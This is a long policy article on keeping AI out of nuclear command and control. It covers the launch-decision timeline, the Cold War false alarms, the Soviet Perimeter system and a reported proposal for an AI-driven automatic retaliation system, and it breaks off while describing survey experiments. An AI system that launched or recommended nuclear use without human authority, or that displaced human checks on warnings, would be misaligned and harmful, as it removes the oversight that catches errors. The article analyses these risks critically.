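# Keeping AI out of nuclear command and control: policy prohibitions and technical firewalls

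## How a nuclear launch order is made and where AI could enter

Nuclear command and control is the exercise of authority over nuclear weapons: deciding whether to use them, directing the forces that hold them, and preventing anyone else from doing either. In the United States, only the president has that authority. The president may ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule a launch order (Congressional Research Service, *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces*, 2024). Carrying out the order takes many people and machines, and software already does part of the work.

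AI could do more of the work involved in a nuclear launch order. Governments and researchers worry that an error in an AI system could help to start a nuclear war, and they have proposed two sorts of restriction. A policy prohibition is a promise, doctrine or law stating which nuclear functions AI may not perform. In November 2024, for example, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. A firewall is a technical barrier that stops AI outputs from entering a nuclear channel until a person authorises them. That authorisation is a form of human sign-off, a deliberate act by an authorised person without which the next step cannot happen. Whether governments should forbid certain functions, build barriers or do both depends largely on which steps of the launch process AI would take part in.

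### Authority and the machinery behind it

US doctrine separates nuclear command and control (NC2) from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), though people often use the terms loosely. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* defines NC2 as the president's exercise of authority and direction over nuclear weapon operations. NC3 consists of the people, procedures, facilities, equipment and communications that make this possible. Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) calls NC2 the "ways" and NC3 the "means". For example, the president's choice of a strike is part of NC2, while the radar that detects an incoming missile, the telephone line and the officer who checks the president's code are all part of NC3.

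Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, divides NC2 into five functions. Force management covers assigning, training, deploying and maintaining nuclear forces. Planning means writing and revising plans for using the weapons. Situation monitoring means collecting and assessing information about forces, possible targets and world events. Decision-making is the review and consultation that precede a choice to use nuclear weapons, and force direction means carrying out that choice, including any order to stop. The Department of Defense lists the same five functions under NC3. The difference matters little in itself, since the equipment exists to perform the functions, but a rule barring AI from "NC2" could cover very different things from one barring it from "NC3".

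By some estimates, US nuclear command and control relies on 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026), which the military added piecemeal over decades. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the "always/never" requirement that all of these systems serve. Forces must always be able to carry out a president's order, and no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without that order. AI could help meet the first part of this requirement by finding a route for an order through a damaged network, but it could undermine the second by mistaking a harmless signal for a missile.

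### From detection to launch

Human control is hardest to maintain under launch on warning, in which a country launches a retaliatory strike after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. The National Security Archive (2019) published records showing how this option entered US war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan. The option is attractive because missiles in silos are easy to find and might not survive an attack, but it forces a hasty decision.

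*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out the sequence minute by minute for a Russian missile attack. The times are estimates by Blair, a former missile launch officer, not an official timetable.

Some of the work behind a launch order is done in advance. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces how presidential guidance passes down through the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to planners, who match weapons to targets while lawyers check the results. They produce a "black book" of ready-made strike options, which a former military aide to President Clinton compared to a Denny's breakfast menu. Planners at US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces, keep revising the plans. For instance, if Russia dismantled some missile silos, they would remove those silos from the target list. Saltini,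 Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, expect AI tools to generate, evaluate and re-rank such options continuously as intelligence arrives. AI could therefore influence which options a president has, even if it plays no part in the conference where the president chooses.

About one minute after launch, infrared satellites detect the missile's hot plume. The data go at once to warning teams at STRATCOM, at the Pentagon's National Military Command Center and at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace warning command. By minute four, the teams at NORAD and STRATCOM must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America.

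Missile warning already relies on rule-based software that identifies a launch and its trajectory and passes the result to human operators for validation, as Mishra and Reiner (2025) describe in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*. They also describe Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Newer machine learning could search the same data for subtler patterns, separate warheads from decoys and compare a track with intelligence reports. It could also propose the confidence rating, which would be a much bigger change than faster sorting because the rating determines whether anyone alerts the president.

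If confidence is medium or high, officials notify the president between minutes four and nine and dial in whichever advisers they can reach. Former officials told Knight-Boyle that progressively more senior people normally join the call, but that in a massive surprise attack the duty officers would probably bring in the president immediately. Blair adds that senior advisers sometimes miss the call, in exercises and in real events, and that those who join only listen unless the president asks for their views. The STRATCOM commander then has about a minute to explain the threat, the response options and their consequences, and to recommend a response.

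A minute is very little time for all that, so this is the obvious place for decision support, which is software that gathers, ranks or summarises information or options for a person who decides. Such software could show the threat on a map, estimate casualties for each option or suggest a course of action. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress ordered, recommended better tools for showing a president critical information in a crisis, as a complement to the voice conference. An AI summary is one way to meet that need, though the study was not about AI in particular.

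Ground radars detect the missiles between minutes ten and fifteen, providing confirmation from a second type of sensor. By then, on Blair's timetable, the president has already heard the options. Computers update the predicted impact points, and AI could speed up that calculation too, or flag a disagreement between the radar and satellite tracks.

The president deliberates from about minute ten to minute seventeen. A military aide has brought the "football", the briefcase that holds the black book. The president can pick a prepared option, ask STRATCOM to draw up a new one or wait. Planners can assemble a small new strike fairly quickly, and AI could shorten the work further by drafting targets, weapons and timings for them to check. It could also recommend an option. In the most extreme case, software could make the choice itself, which the two presidents' 2024 statement rules out.

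At about minute seventeen, the president tells the Pentagon war room which option to execute. Officers there demand proof of identity, which the president provides with codes from a card known as the "biscuit". An AI imitation of the president's voice would fail this check without the codes, but the check does not establish whether the president was well informed.

The war room formats and sends the launch order between minutes eighteen and twenty. Blair says the order is half the length of a tweet. It contains the launch time, the chosen option, codes that unlock the weapons and codes that authenticate the message, and it goes directly to submarines, bombers and missile crews. Saltini and colleagues report that pre-programmed systems can already compose such messages once a human has decided. AI might also choose how to route them through a network under attack. People make mistakes at this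 stage too. Blair knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

Crews authenticate the message by minute twenty-two. Land-based missile crews then set the targets, unlock the weapons and send the launch signals, and the missiles leave their silos over the next five minutes. The first Russian warheads land between minutes twenty-seven and thirty, and US submarines begin firing a few minutes later. Software could in principle take over the crews' tasks, since most are checking codes and following a fixed procedure, but this would remove the last people able to notice that something was wrong and stop.

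### How long the president has to think

Blair's timetable gives the president roughly seven minutes to decide whether to launch. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who put the figure below ten. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two to three minutes at best, after subtracting the time needed to rule out a false alarm and launch the missiles. The estimates differ because the analysts make different assumptions about how long the other steps take. All of them concern missiles that fly for about thirty minutes. Missiles from submarines near the US coast could arrive in half that time, before the president would have given an order on Blair's timetable. The sequence would then have to run much faster, or the president would have to retaliate after the first explosions.

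A president could wait half an hour and still have forces to retaliate with, because bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis and submarines at sea may well survive an attack on US territory. Some analysts would give up prompt launch for this reason. Chambers and colleagues disagreed. They thought that the ability to respond quickly helps to deter an attack, and recommended keeping it while preparing advisers better and making forces and communications more likely to survive.

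The dispute matters here because the best argument for using AI is that it saves time. If software can do in seconds what takes a warning team three minutes, the president might have ten minutes to think instead of seven. The extra time helps only if the president uses it to think and the faster assessment is at least as accurate as the slower one. Shanahan accepts that AI could improve early warning but judges that the risks of greatly accelerating nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

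### What a human in the loop can catch

Officials usually answer worries about AI in nuclear command by promising to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a system cannot act until a person approves. Cortino and Murphy explain that this gives a human the authority to decide whether to use lethal force and the moral responsibility for that decision. It does not ensure that the person has accurate information. If an AI system wrongly reported 200 incoming warheads and the president approved a strike in response, the requirement for human approval would still be met.

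Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, makes this worse. Shanahan expects it to be strongest in a crisis, when people are short of time and under extreme stress. Decision-support software is therefore harder to classify than it looks. Formally, it only informs the person in charge, but if that person has only a minute to read its recommendation and no independent way to check it, the recommendation may in practice determine the decision.

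Legal bans and technical firewalls that cover only the launch order would not stop AI from influencing the decision earlier. A law that forbids AI to order a launch applies at minute seventeen, but not to the confidence rating at minute four. Lawmakers could extend the ban to warning and planning, but unless they defined AI carefully, they would outlaw rule-based software on which missile warning already depends. A firewall around the transmission of orders would keep an AI system from sending a launch message, but would not stop the president from sending one because of false information from AI. Engineers could add an earlier barrier, such as one between the AI analysis and the warning team, but someone would then have to review each output before it passed, in a process that allows about three minutes from detection to the first confidence report. Some of the relevant AI would also be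 outside NC3, because nuclear commanders also use sensors and intelligence that serve conventional forces.

It is unclear how much modern AI the nuclear system already contains. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3 or formal nuclear decision-making. Two months earlier, Saltini and colleagues thought it highly likely that integration was under way. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since some writers count the decades-old automation in missile warning as AI. Saltini and colleagues' stronger evidence is STRATCOM's stated wish to use AI in modernising NC3. They also cite work by OpenAI and Anthropic with US nuclear weapons laboratories, but laboratory research is weak evidence of what warning centres use.

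### Other nuclear-armed states

The nine nuclear-armed states organise command differently. Saltini and colleagues group Russia with the United States because both have vast networks from the Cold War, with hundreds of linked systems under a single decision-maker, and both must replace ageing parts without ever shutting the network down. China's system is simpler and has less old hardware to work around, so China can adopt new technology faster, presumably including AI.

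India and Pakistan place nuclear decisions under collective bodies. India's Nuclear Command Authority has a Political Council, which the prime minister chairs, and an Executive Council that supports it. Pakistan's prime minister leads a National Command Authority, whose military-run secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, handles nuclear matters. Both countries concentrate their command hubs near the political centre and have fewer backup facilities than the United States or Russia, so the failure of one hub could do more damage. All these countries could adopt the same written promise that humans will decide on nuclear use, but engineers would have to design a firewall for each country's own channels, and outsiders know little about most of them.

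## The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet warning systems falsely reported nuclear attacks at least three times. Each time, the people on duty worked out that the report was false. None of the systems used modern AI, but the incidents are the best available evidence about when people can catch a nuclear warning system's errors. Declassified memos and official investigations cover the two American cases in detail, while accounts of the Soviet case rest mostly on what officers recalled years later.

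### Two kinds of sensor

The US checks satellite warnings against ground radars, a practice called dual phenomenology because the two sensor types work on different physical principles. The satellites detect heat, while the radars track solid objects. In the Senate investigation *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) called this practice a "fundamental and critical design feature" of missile warning.

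Something that fools radar will usually not fool an infrared satellite, and vice versa. In October 1960, for example, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). An infrared satellite would have seen no rocket plumes, but there was none to consult. The order in which sensors detect an attack can also help identify a false alarm. When a computer error at one radar raised an alarm in June 1978, Odom (1978) told the White House in *Daily Report Item* that an attack had seemed very unlikely from the start, because that radar was among the last in the warning sequence. Other sensors should already have seen any missiles.

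Misleading signals were common. Four command posts assessed them by conference call: NORAD, the Strategic Air Command (which ran the bombers and land-based missiles), the Pentagon's command center and its alternate in Maryland. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine calls and another 78 about possible threats to North America. If a threat still seemed possible, they convened a threat assessment conference with more senior officers. The highest level, a missile attack conference, would have included the president, but as of October 1980 nobody had convened one.

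### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's live warning display showed a simulated Soviet attack. The simulation involved 1,400 missiles, according to records published by the National Security Archive. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that the pattern matched an all-out strike on command centers, bombers and land-based missiles, and that it appeared at all four command posts.

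*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded the account that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but within sixty seconds officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that something was wrong. They could tell because some sensors sent data straight to them as well as through NORAD. The satellites and radars were working, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars had detected nothing. A threat assessment conference dismissed the attack in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's formal assessment.

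In the textbook use of dual phenomenology, a radar corrects a satellite or the reverse. Here the error arose in a computer that handled the sensors' data, and both types of sensor contradicted it. The staff could see the contradiction only because the data also reached them by a second route. If everything had passed through the NORAD computer, all four command posts would have seen the same false attack, and their agreement would not have shown that it was real.

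Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces did. Brown's account is probably more reliable, since it was classified and he admitted other mistakes in it. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) is less trustworthy. In it, the department told NATO allies that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert, but the political scientist Scott Sagan later found that no such alert had occurred. American diplomats were then seeking allied support for new missiles in Europe and had good reason to make the episode look orderly.

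The simulation came from software NORAD was testing on its new computer, not from someone loading the wrong tape, as newspapers reported, and nobody could explain how it reached the live display. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that months of testing had failed to reproduce the fault, and left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused it. NORAD had previously asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alarm, the military banned unannounced connections between test computers and the main system and spent $16 million on a separate test facility.

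Before that facility opened, test data appeared as real twice more, on 5 and 6 March 1980. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) attributes the first error to a radar computer that treated a simulated target as real, and the second to an operator in Australia who put a switch in the wrong position. The new precautions made both errors easy to recognise, though they did not prevent them, because a NORAD general was monitoring both tests and everyone involved in the second had received 72 hours' notice.

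### June 1980: twos in place of zeros

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at the Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the count soon reached 200. Officers telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of any launch.

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) gives the rest of the sequence. In less than two minutes, the Strategic Air Command ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. After six minutes, its display showed another 2,020 land-based missiles. After twelve, the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly all landed.

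Hart and Goldwater found that staff at every command post concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and staff at different posts were seeing different things. The bomber alert still lasted about half an hour while officers looked for the source.

Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages. To check its communication lines, NORAD continuously sent messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some zeros with twos. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and showed no missiles, but its staff could not see what they were sending to everyone else.

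One of these false alarms may have nearly reached the president. In a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive, former defense secretary Robert Gates recounts that Odom telephoned Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate and was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates dates this to November 1979 and Kimball to June 1980, which fits the twos and zeros better. Brzezinski had no sensor data at home, so only people with access to it could check the report.

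Engineers installed software to catch the fault if it recurred. The fault recurred on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the software failed to stop it. Bomber crews started their engines again, although staff kept the alarm from escalating to a threat assessment conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). NORAD then switched to a backup computer. It later added a display of what it was sending and programs that checked outgoing messages against the original data, and it changed the line-check message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before alerting crews.

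### September 1983: five missiles

The Soviet alarm of 1983 came at a worse time. *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (The World, 2015) describes a secret American review from 1990 that concluded the United States might inadvertently have put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger" that year. On 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a satellite warning center near Moscow when the computer repeatedly reported American missile launches, five in all. UPI (2019) attributes the false reports to sunlight reflecting off clouds.

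Petrov reported a false alarm, after about five minutes by his later account. The Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) gives two of his reasons: the warning system was new, and a real American attack would hardly have involved only five missiles. Soviet radars never confirmed the launches, but they could not detect missiles until these rose above the horizon, so Petrov had to decide before radar could confirm or rule out an attack. Later accounts mention corrections to the satellite system, but no public Soviet list of repairs comparable to the American ones is known.

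Petrov was right, but his reasoning, that a real attack would be massive, was riskier than the checks at NORAD. A country might open a war with a few missiles aimed at command centers. The same reasoning would also have failed in November 1979, when the screens showed a massive attack.

### What people needed in order to disbelieve the machine

In all three cases a person could reject the warning, but that power alone would have been of little use. People caught the errors because they also had other evidence, time to consider it and the freedom to conclude that the machine was wrong. In November 1979, an officer who had only NORAD's display, and whose job was to sign if it showed an attack, would probably have signed.

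The American officers had better evidence than Petrov but little time to spare. Six minutes is longer than Blair's timetable allows warning teams for their first confidence report. Odom took part in several of these conference calls. In an autumn 1979 memo, which the National Security Archive has published, he argued against launching land-based missiles quickly on electronic warning because the warning systems were "just not good enough".

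Officers who doubted a warning sometimes departed from procedure. On 3 October 1979, a radar reported with high confidence that a submarine had fired a missile towards the sea off Oregon. Odom (1979) noted in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the duty officer should technically have brought Brzezinski, Brown and the top military commander into the call, but that the officers considered this and at first held off. The object was a piece of a rocket falling from orbit. By contrast, on 3 June 1980 the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even though NORAD had already confirmed that there was no threat, because a conference had triggered the procedure.

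This freedom is also risky, because people who learn to distrust warnings may dismiss a real one. Brown raised this danger with Carter after the June alarms. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers, who had handled the false data well, would have recognised a real attack that followed a burst of stray data.

### Whether the record flatters people

The historical record is biased toward false alarms that ended well, as these three did. If an officer had believed one and a nuclear war had followed, there might be nobody left to record the failure. Even without this bias, three successes would be weak evidence that human checks are reliable, since a check that failed one time in five would still catch three false alarms in a row about half the time.

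The routine assessments are a larger sample. In the eighteen months to June 1980, American officers evaluated 147 possible threats in missile display conferences, and none led to a missile attack conference. But most of these threats were probably much easier to judge than a realistic simulation of an all-out attack.

Circumstances also helped. Sagan argues that officers might have reacted more dangerously if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Such a coincidence was possible, since in March 1980 the projected path of a Soviet missile on a training launch covered parts of Alaska, Canada and Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, recorded that officers needed five minutes to establish that it had landed in Kamchatka. American officers also could not control how Soviet officers would interpret bombers starting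 their engines. A Pentagon official whom journalists asked about a chain reaction of alerts could not rule one out.

The objection is right that these cases cannot establish how often people succeed. They are better evidence of what people need to succeed, because the American records show which data the officers consulted and when.

### Whether better automation would have prevented the alarms

Machines largely caused the American false alarms, and better machines might have prevented them. According to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 were preventable, and most of the remedies were ordinary engineering, such as separate test equipment and automatic error checks. GAO did not consider sensor misreadings preventable in the same way, since no system can cover every exception. GAO later testified that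 false events had continued despite NORAD's repairs.

AI might help with some of those misreadings. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) suggests that it could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or spot odd readings that indicate a faulty sensor. Such software might have recognised the sunlit clouds that caused Petrov's false alarm, if its training data had included similar reflections. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) accepts that automation can improve reliability and give people more time to decide, but warns that it is often brittle in unfamiliar situations.

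The simulated attack of 1979 would have been a harder test. Software that examined only the processed warning data would have found the realistic attack that the simulation contained. To reject it, the software would have needed the separate sensor feed that the officers had. How engineers connect AI to the warning system therefore matters as much as how accurate the AI is. A program that runs alongside the existing feeds and flags disagreements would give officers another check, but one that merges the feeds into a single confidence rating could remove the check they used in 1979. Participants in a roundtable summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) warned that merging early-warning data with AI could make accidental error more likely.

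## The Soviet Perimeter system and the case for automatic retaliation

During the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, officers had a few minutes to reject a machine's warning. Soviet engineers built Perimeter to address a different danger, that an American strike would kill everyone able to order retaliation. The system could send launch orders to Soviet missiles after the leadership in Moscow had stopped communicating. Western writers usually call it Dead Hand, though some Russian accounts use that name only for the sensors that would trigger it. Perimeter has come closer to launching nuclear weapons automatically than any other known system, but former Soviet officials disagree about how much it could do without human help.

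### How Perimeter worked

*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) collects interviews with Soviet officers and weapons designers, several of whom had feared an American first strike. General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles, said the Soviet Union planned to launch before American warheads landed. Satellites would detect an attack about 30 minutes before impact, radars would confirm it about 14 minutes before, and an order from Moscow would reach every launch site in 13 seconds.

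That plan depended on leaders being alive and reachable. Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party official who joined the interview, thought the Pershing II missiles that the United States deployed in Europe could only be meant for the leadership in Moscow, because they could not reach most Soviet missiles. Perimeter was a backup in case such an attack succeeded.

Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described Perimeter's launch sequence from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest military body, would send a "fail deadly" message to a radio station, probably in a bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow. The message contained part of the codes that unlock the missiles, which the General Staff normally withheld so that nobody below it could launch without permission. If the station's instruments then registered both a break in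 communications with the General Staff and nuclear explosions nearby, the station could, without further orders, compose a launch order and transmit it through a buried antenna to sites up to 600 miles away.

Rockets at those sites carried radio transmitters. They would record the order, launch themselves and broadcast it for about 30 minutes while flying over the Soviet missile fields. Missiles in silos and on trucks would fire when they received the signal, without any action by their crews.

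The Soviet military tested Perimeter on 13 November 1984. A simulated war room in Leningrad activated a radio station, which sent the launch order to a communications rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to a test range on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked two launches 40 minutes apart, which looked at the time like an ordinary test. The launches are good evidence that a rocket could relay an order and fire a missile, but weaker evidence about Perimeter's sensors, because nobody tracking the missiles could tell whether instruments or a person had prompted the station to transmit.

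### How much of it was automatic

Korobushin said in December 1992 that the complete system was in place. A combination of light, radioactivity and air pressure would trigger the command rockets, and "there was no need for anyone to push a button". When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake might set it off, he replied that the system was switched off and would be activated only in a crisis.

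Nine months later, the missile engineer Viktor Surikov gave Hines and colleagues a very different account. He said that he and his subordinates had designed the sensor trigger and two senior officials had approved it, but it "was never realized". Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, apparently chief of the General Staff by then, had rejected the design on the advice of Korobushin, a general he trusted.

Surikov had little reason to invent the failure of his own project. But Korobushin brought up the system while arguing that an American nuclear strategy would have been futile, and it would have helped his argument if the automatic system had been finished. Surikov's version also fits the 1984 test, since the General Staff could have kept the command rockets and left the decision to fire them to people. However, both records are summaries that the interviewers wrote from notes, so they may not reflect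 either man's words precisely.

The role of the crew is also unclear. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a RAND analysis of how the United States and Russia might start a nuclear war by mistake, gives the crew a larger role, in which an operator in a hardened bunker would make the final decision about whether to launch. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) likewise describes a system that would hand launch authority to a lower-level official once contact with the leadership had failed.

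If the crew merely followed a checklist when certain lights came on, Perimeter was an automatic system in which people carried out a few of the steps. If the operator was free to refuse, it was more like a way to pass authority from dead leaders to a living officer. Even then, Barrett notes, the operator would know little beyond what the system showed.

It is uncertain whether Russia still uses Perimeter. In 1993 Blair thought that Russia was spending heavily to modernise it. *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, a post on a blog about Russian defence policy, translates an interview, apparently from 2018, in which General Viktor Yesin said that Perimeter was functioning and had even been improved. The blog also summarises an earlier newspaper article by a retired colonel, Mikhail Timoshenko, who wrote that Russia had taken the system off combat duty in June 1995 at American insistence. Yesin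 is probably the better witness, since he led the main staff of the rocket forces from 1994 to 1996 and would presumably have known about a withdrawal. But he did not mention sensors, so he may have meant only that the command rockets still worked.

### Waiting instead of launching on warning

Perimeter could have made a mistaken war less likely. Part of the case for launch on warning is that leaders who wait may not live to give the order. With Perimeter, they could respond to an ambiguous warning by sending the activation message and waiting to see whether anything exploded. If Petrov's superiors had believed the false report of five American missiles in 1983, activating Perimeter would have been far safer than launching, because no warheads would have arrived to trigger it.

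Barrett suggests that Perimeter's most important audience was Soviet generals, who might accept it as an alternative to striking first or launching on warning if they trusted it. He adds that some Western analysts have therefore considered it less dangerous than a launch-on-warning posture. A Soviet audience would also explain the secrecy, which makes no sense in a system intended to frighten Americans.

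Perimeter protects the order to launch but not the missiles. Yesin said that by the time it operated, Russia would have few missiles left. In the same interview he argued that Russia would have to adopt a doctrine of pre-emptive attack if the United States stationed missiles in Europe, so he evidently did not think Perimeter made it safe for Russia to wait. Surikov told Hines and colleagues that the basic Soviet position had been to strike first, because knowledgeable leaders doubted that their missiles and communications could survive an attack. An automatic system would reassure such leaders only if enough of their forces could also survive.

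### From a false signal to a launch

Barrett used a fault tree to show how Perimeter might launch by mistake. A fault tree is a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the events that must combine to cause it. Russia would need to have a working system, perceive a crisis and switch the system on. The sensors would then have to register an apparent nuclear explosion near Moscow at about the time communications failed. Finally, the operator would have to let the launch proceed.

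Most of the errors behind the earlier false alarms could not have met these conditions, because sunlight on clouds and faulty chips in warning computers don't cause tremors or blasts in Moscow. A meteorite might cause both. Barrett cites estimates that about eight asteroids a year explode with the energy of at least a kiloton of TNT, and about one with at least 20 kilotons. After one exploded over the Pacific in October 1990, the US Department of Defense took months to identify it. But a meteorite would have to arrive near Moscow during a crisis, which is very unlikely in any given year.

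An attack by someone other than the United States is a more serious possibility. In Barrett's scenario, Russian leaders have activated Perimeter during a standoff with NATO, and cyberattacks are already disrupting communications. Terrorists detonate a nuclear weapon near Washington and another in the Moscow region two minutes later. The official in the bunker feels the explosion, sees that the sensors have classed it as nuclear and cannot reach headquarters. The official does not know about the Washington explosion and has an hour to decide whether to launch at the United States. A Chinese attack could look the same from the bunker.

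Requiring two signs of attack offers weaker protection than the American practice of checking satellites against radars, because a single event can cause both signs. Suppose, for illustration, that an apparent explosion and a loss of contact would each occur without an attack in one crisis out of a hundred. Both would occur in one crisis out of ten thousand if they were unrelated, but in one out of a hundred if the explosion itself cut the lines. The official would also lack a separate source of data that could contradict the display, which the American officers had in November 1979.

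The risk depends heavily on whether the system is left off. Barrett points out that if Russia kept Perimeter on in peacetime, there would be some chance of a mistaken launch even if no crisis ever occurred.

### The proposal for an American version

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need a dead hand of its own, "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" (quoted in Schwartz and Horowitz, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, 2026). Hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to respond to an attack, so an enemy might hope to disable American command before the president could act. If retaliation would follow anyway, the enemy would gain nothing by killing the president. Schwartz and Horowitz note that Lowther and McGiffin have since repeated the argument.

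Such a system would gain the most time if it fired on warning, but a simulated attack like the one in November 1979 could then start a war, with no officer to dismiss it. Waiting for nuclear explosions on American soil would avoid most false alarms. Shorter warning times would then matter much less than whether enough weapons and communications survived.

The United States has prepared for the loss of its leaders without automating retaliation. Blair wrote that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had advance authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. The conditions for Perimeter are nearly the same, but it relies on sensors rather than officers to detect them. An officer might use the authority without good cause, but can also question whether an explosion came from an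 American or a Soviet weapon.

Other objections concern AI itself. A system would have very little real data on nuclear war to learn from, and the data its designers choose can mislead it. Schwartz and Horowitz give the example of VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Its operators gave it selective data that tended to confirm their belief in American aggression, and its biased results contributed to the war scare of 1983. Automated systems can also do harm before people can step in. In 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. The market later recovered, but the destruction of a city could not be reversed in the same way.

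An enemy might also attack the system. In war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with officers, officials and academics, many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in a rival's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. A country that installed a dead hand to discourage a first strike could therefore give its rival a new reason to attempt one. Even relative optimists about AI in nuclear command, such as Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, would keep a human in the loop for decisions about targeting and using nuclear weapons.

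These objections may matter less to countries that feel more vulnerable. Horowitz and colleagues expect automation to appeal most to states that doubt they could retaliate after a first strike. They add that a government afraid of a coup might automate its forces so that a few trusted people could control them. The United States has less reason than most to accept the risks because it has submarines at sea and a large arsenal.

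### Whether automation makes threats more believable

Lowther and McGiffin want automation for defence, but Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether a state could also use it to get away with aggression. Threats against a nuclear-armed country are ordinarily hard to make convincing, because carrying them out would invite devastating retaliation. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel is likely to win, since the other driver must swerve or crash. Handing the launch decision to a computer might make a nuclear threat convincing in the same way.

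They tested the idea in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. All respondents read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. In the baseline version, President Putin publicly warns NATO not to fire missiles at Russian forces in Estonia or send strike aircraft against them, but does not mention nuclear weapons. Respondents then read a version in which Russia explicitly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries at the first sign that NATO has ignored this warning.

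The explicit threat came in two forms. Putin would make the final decision in the non-automated form, while a computer would make it in the automated form, with Russian AI launching as soon as early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Respondents learned that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the order and, in the automated form, that the system was on. They estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether they would support crossing it.

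The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the public, about half of whom read each form. The second, in February 2024, surveyed about 1,060 and was a stricter test because it dropped the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would decide. The third, in October 2024, used this milder wording with 117 members of Parliament, who each read both forms in random order.

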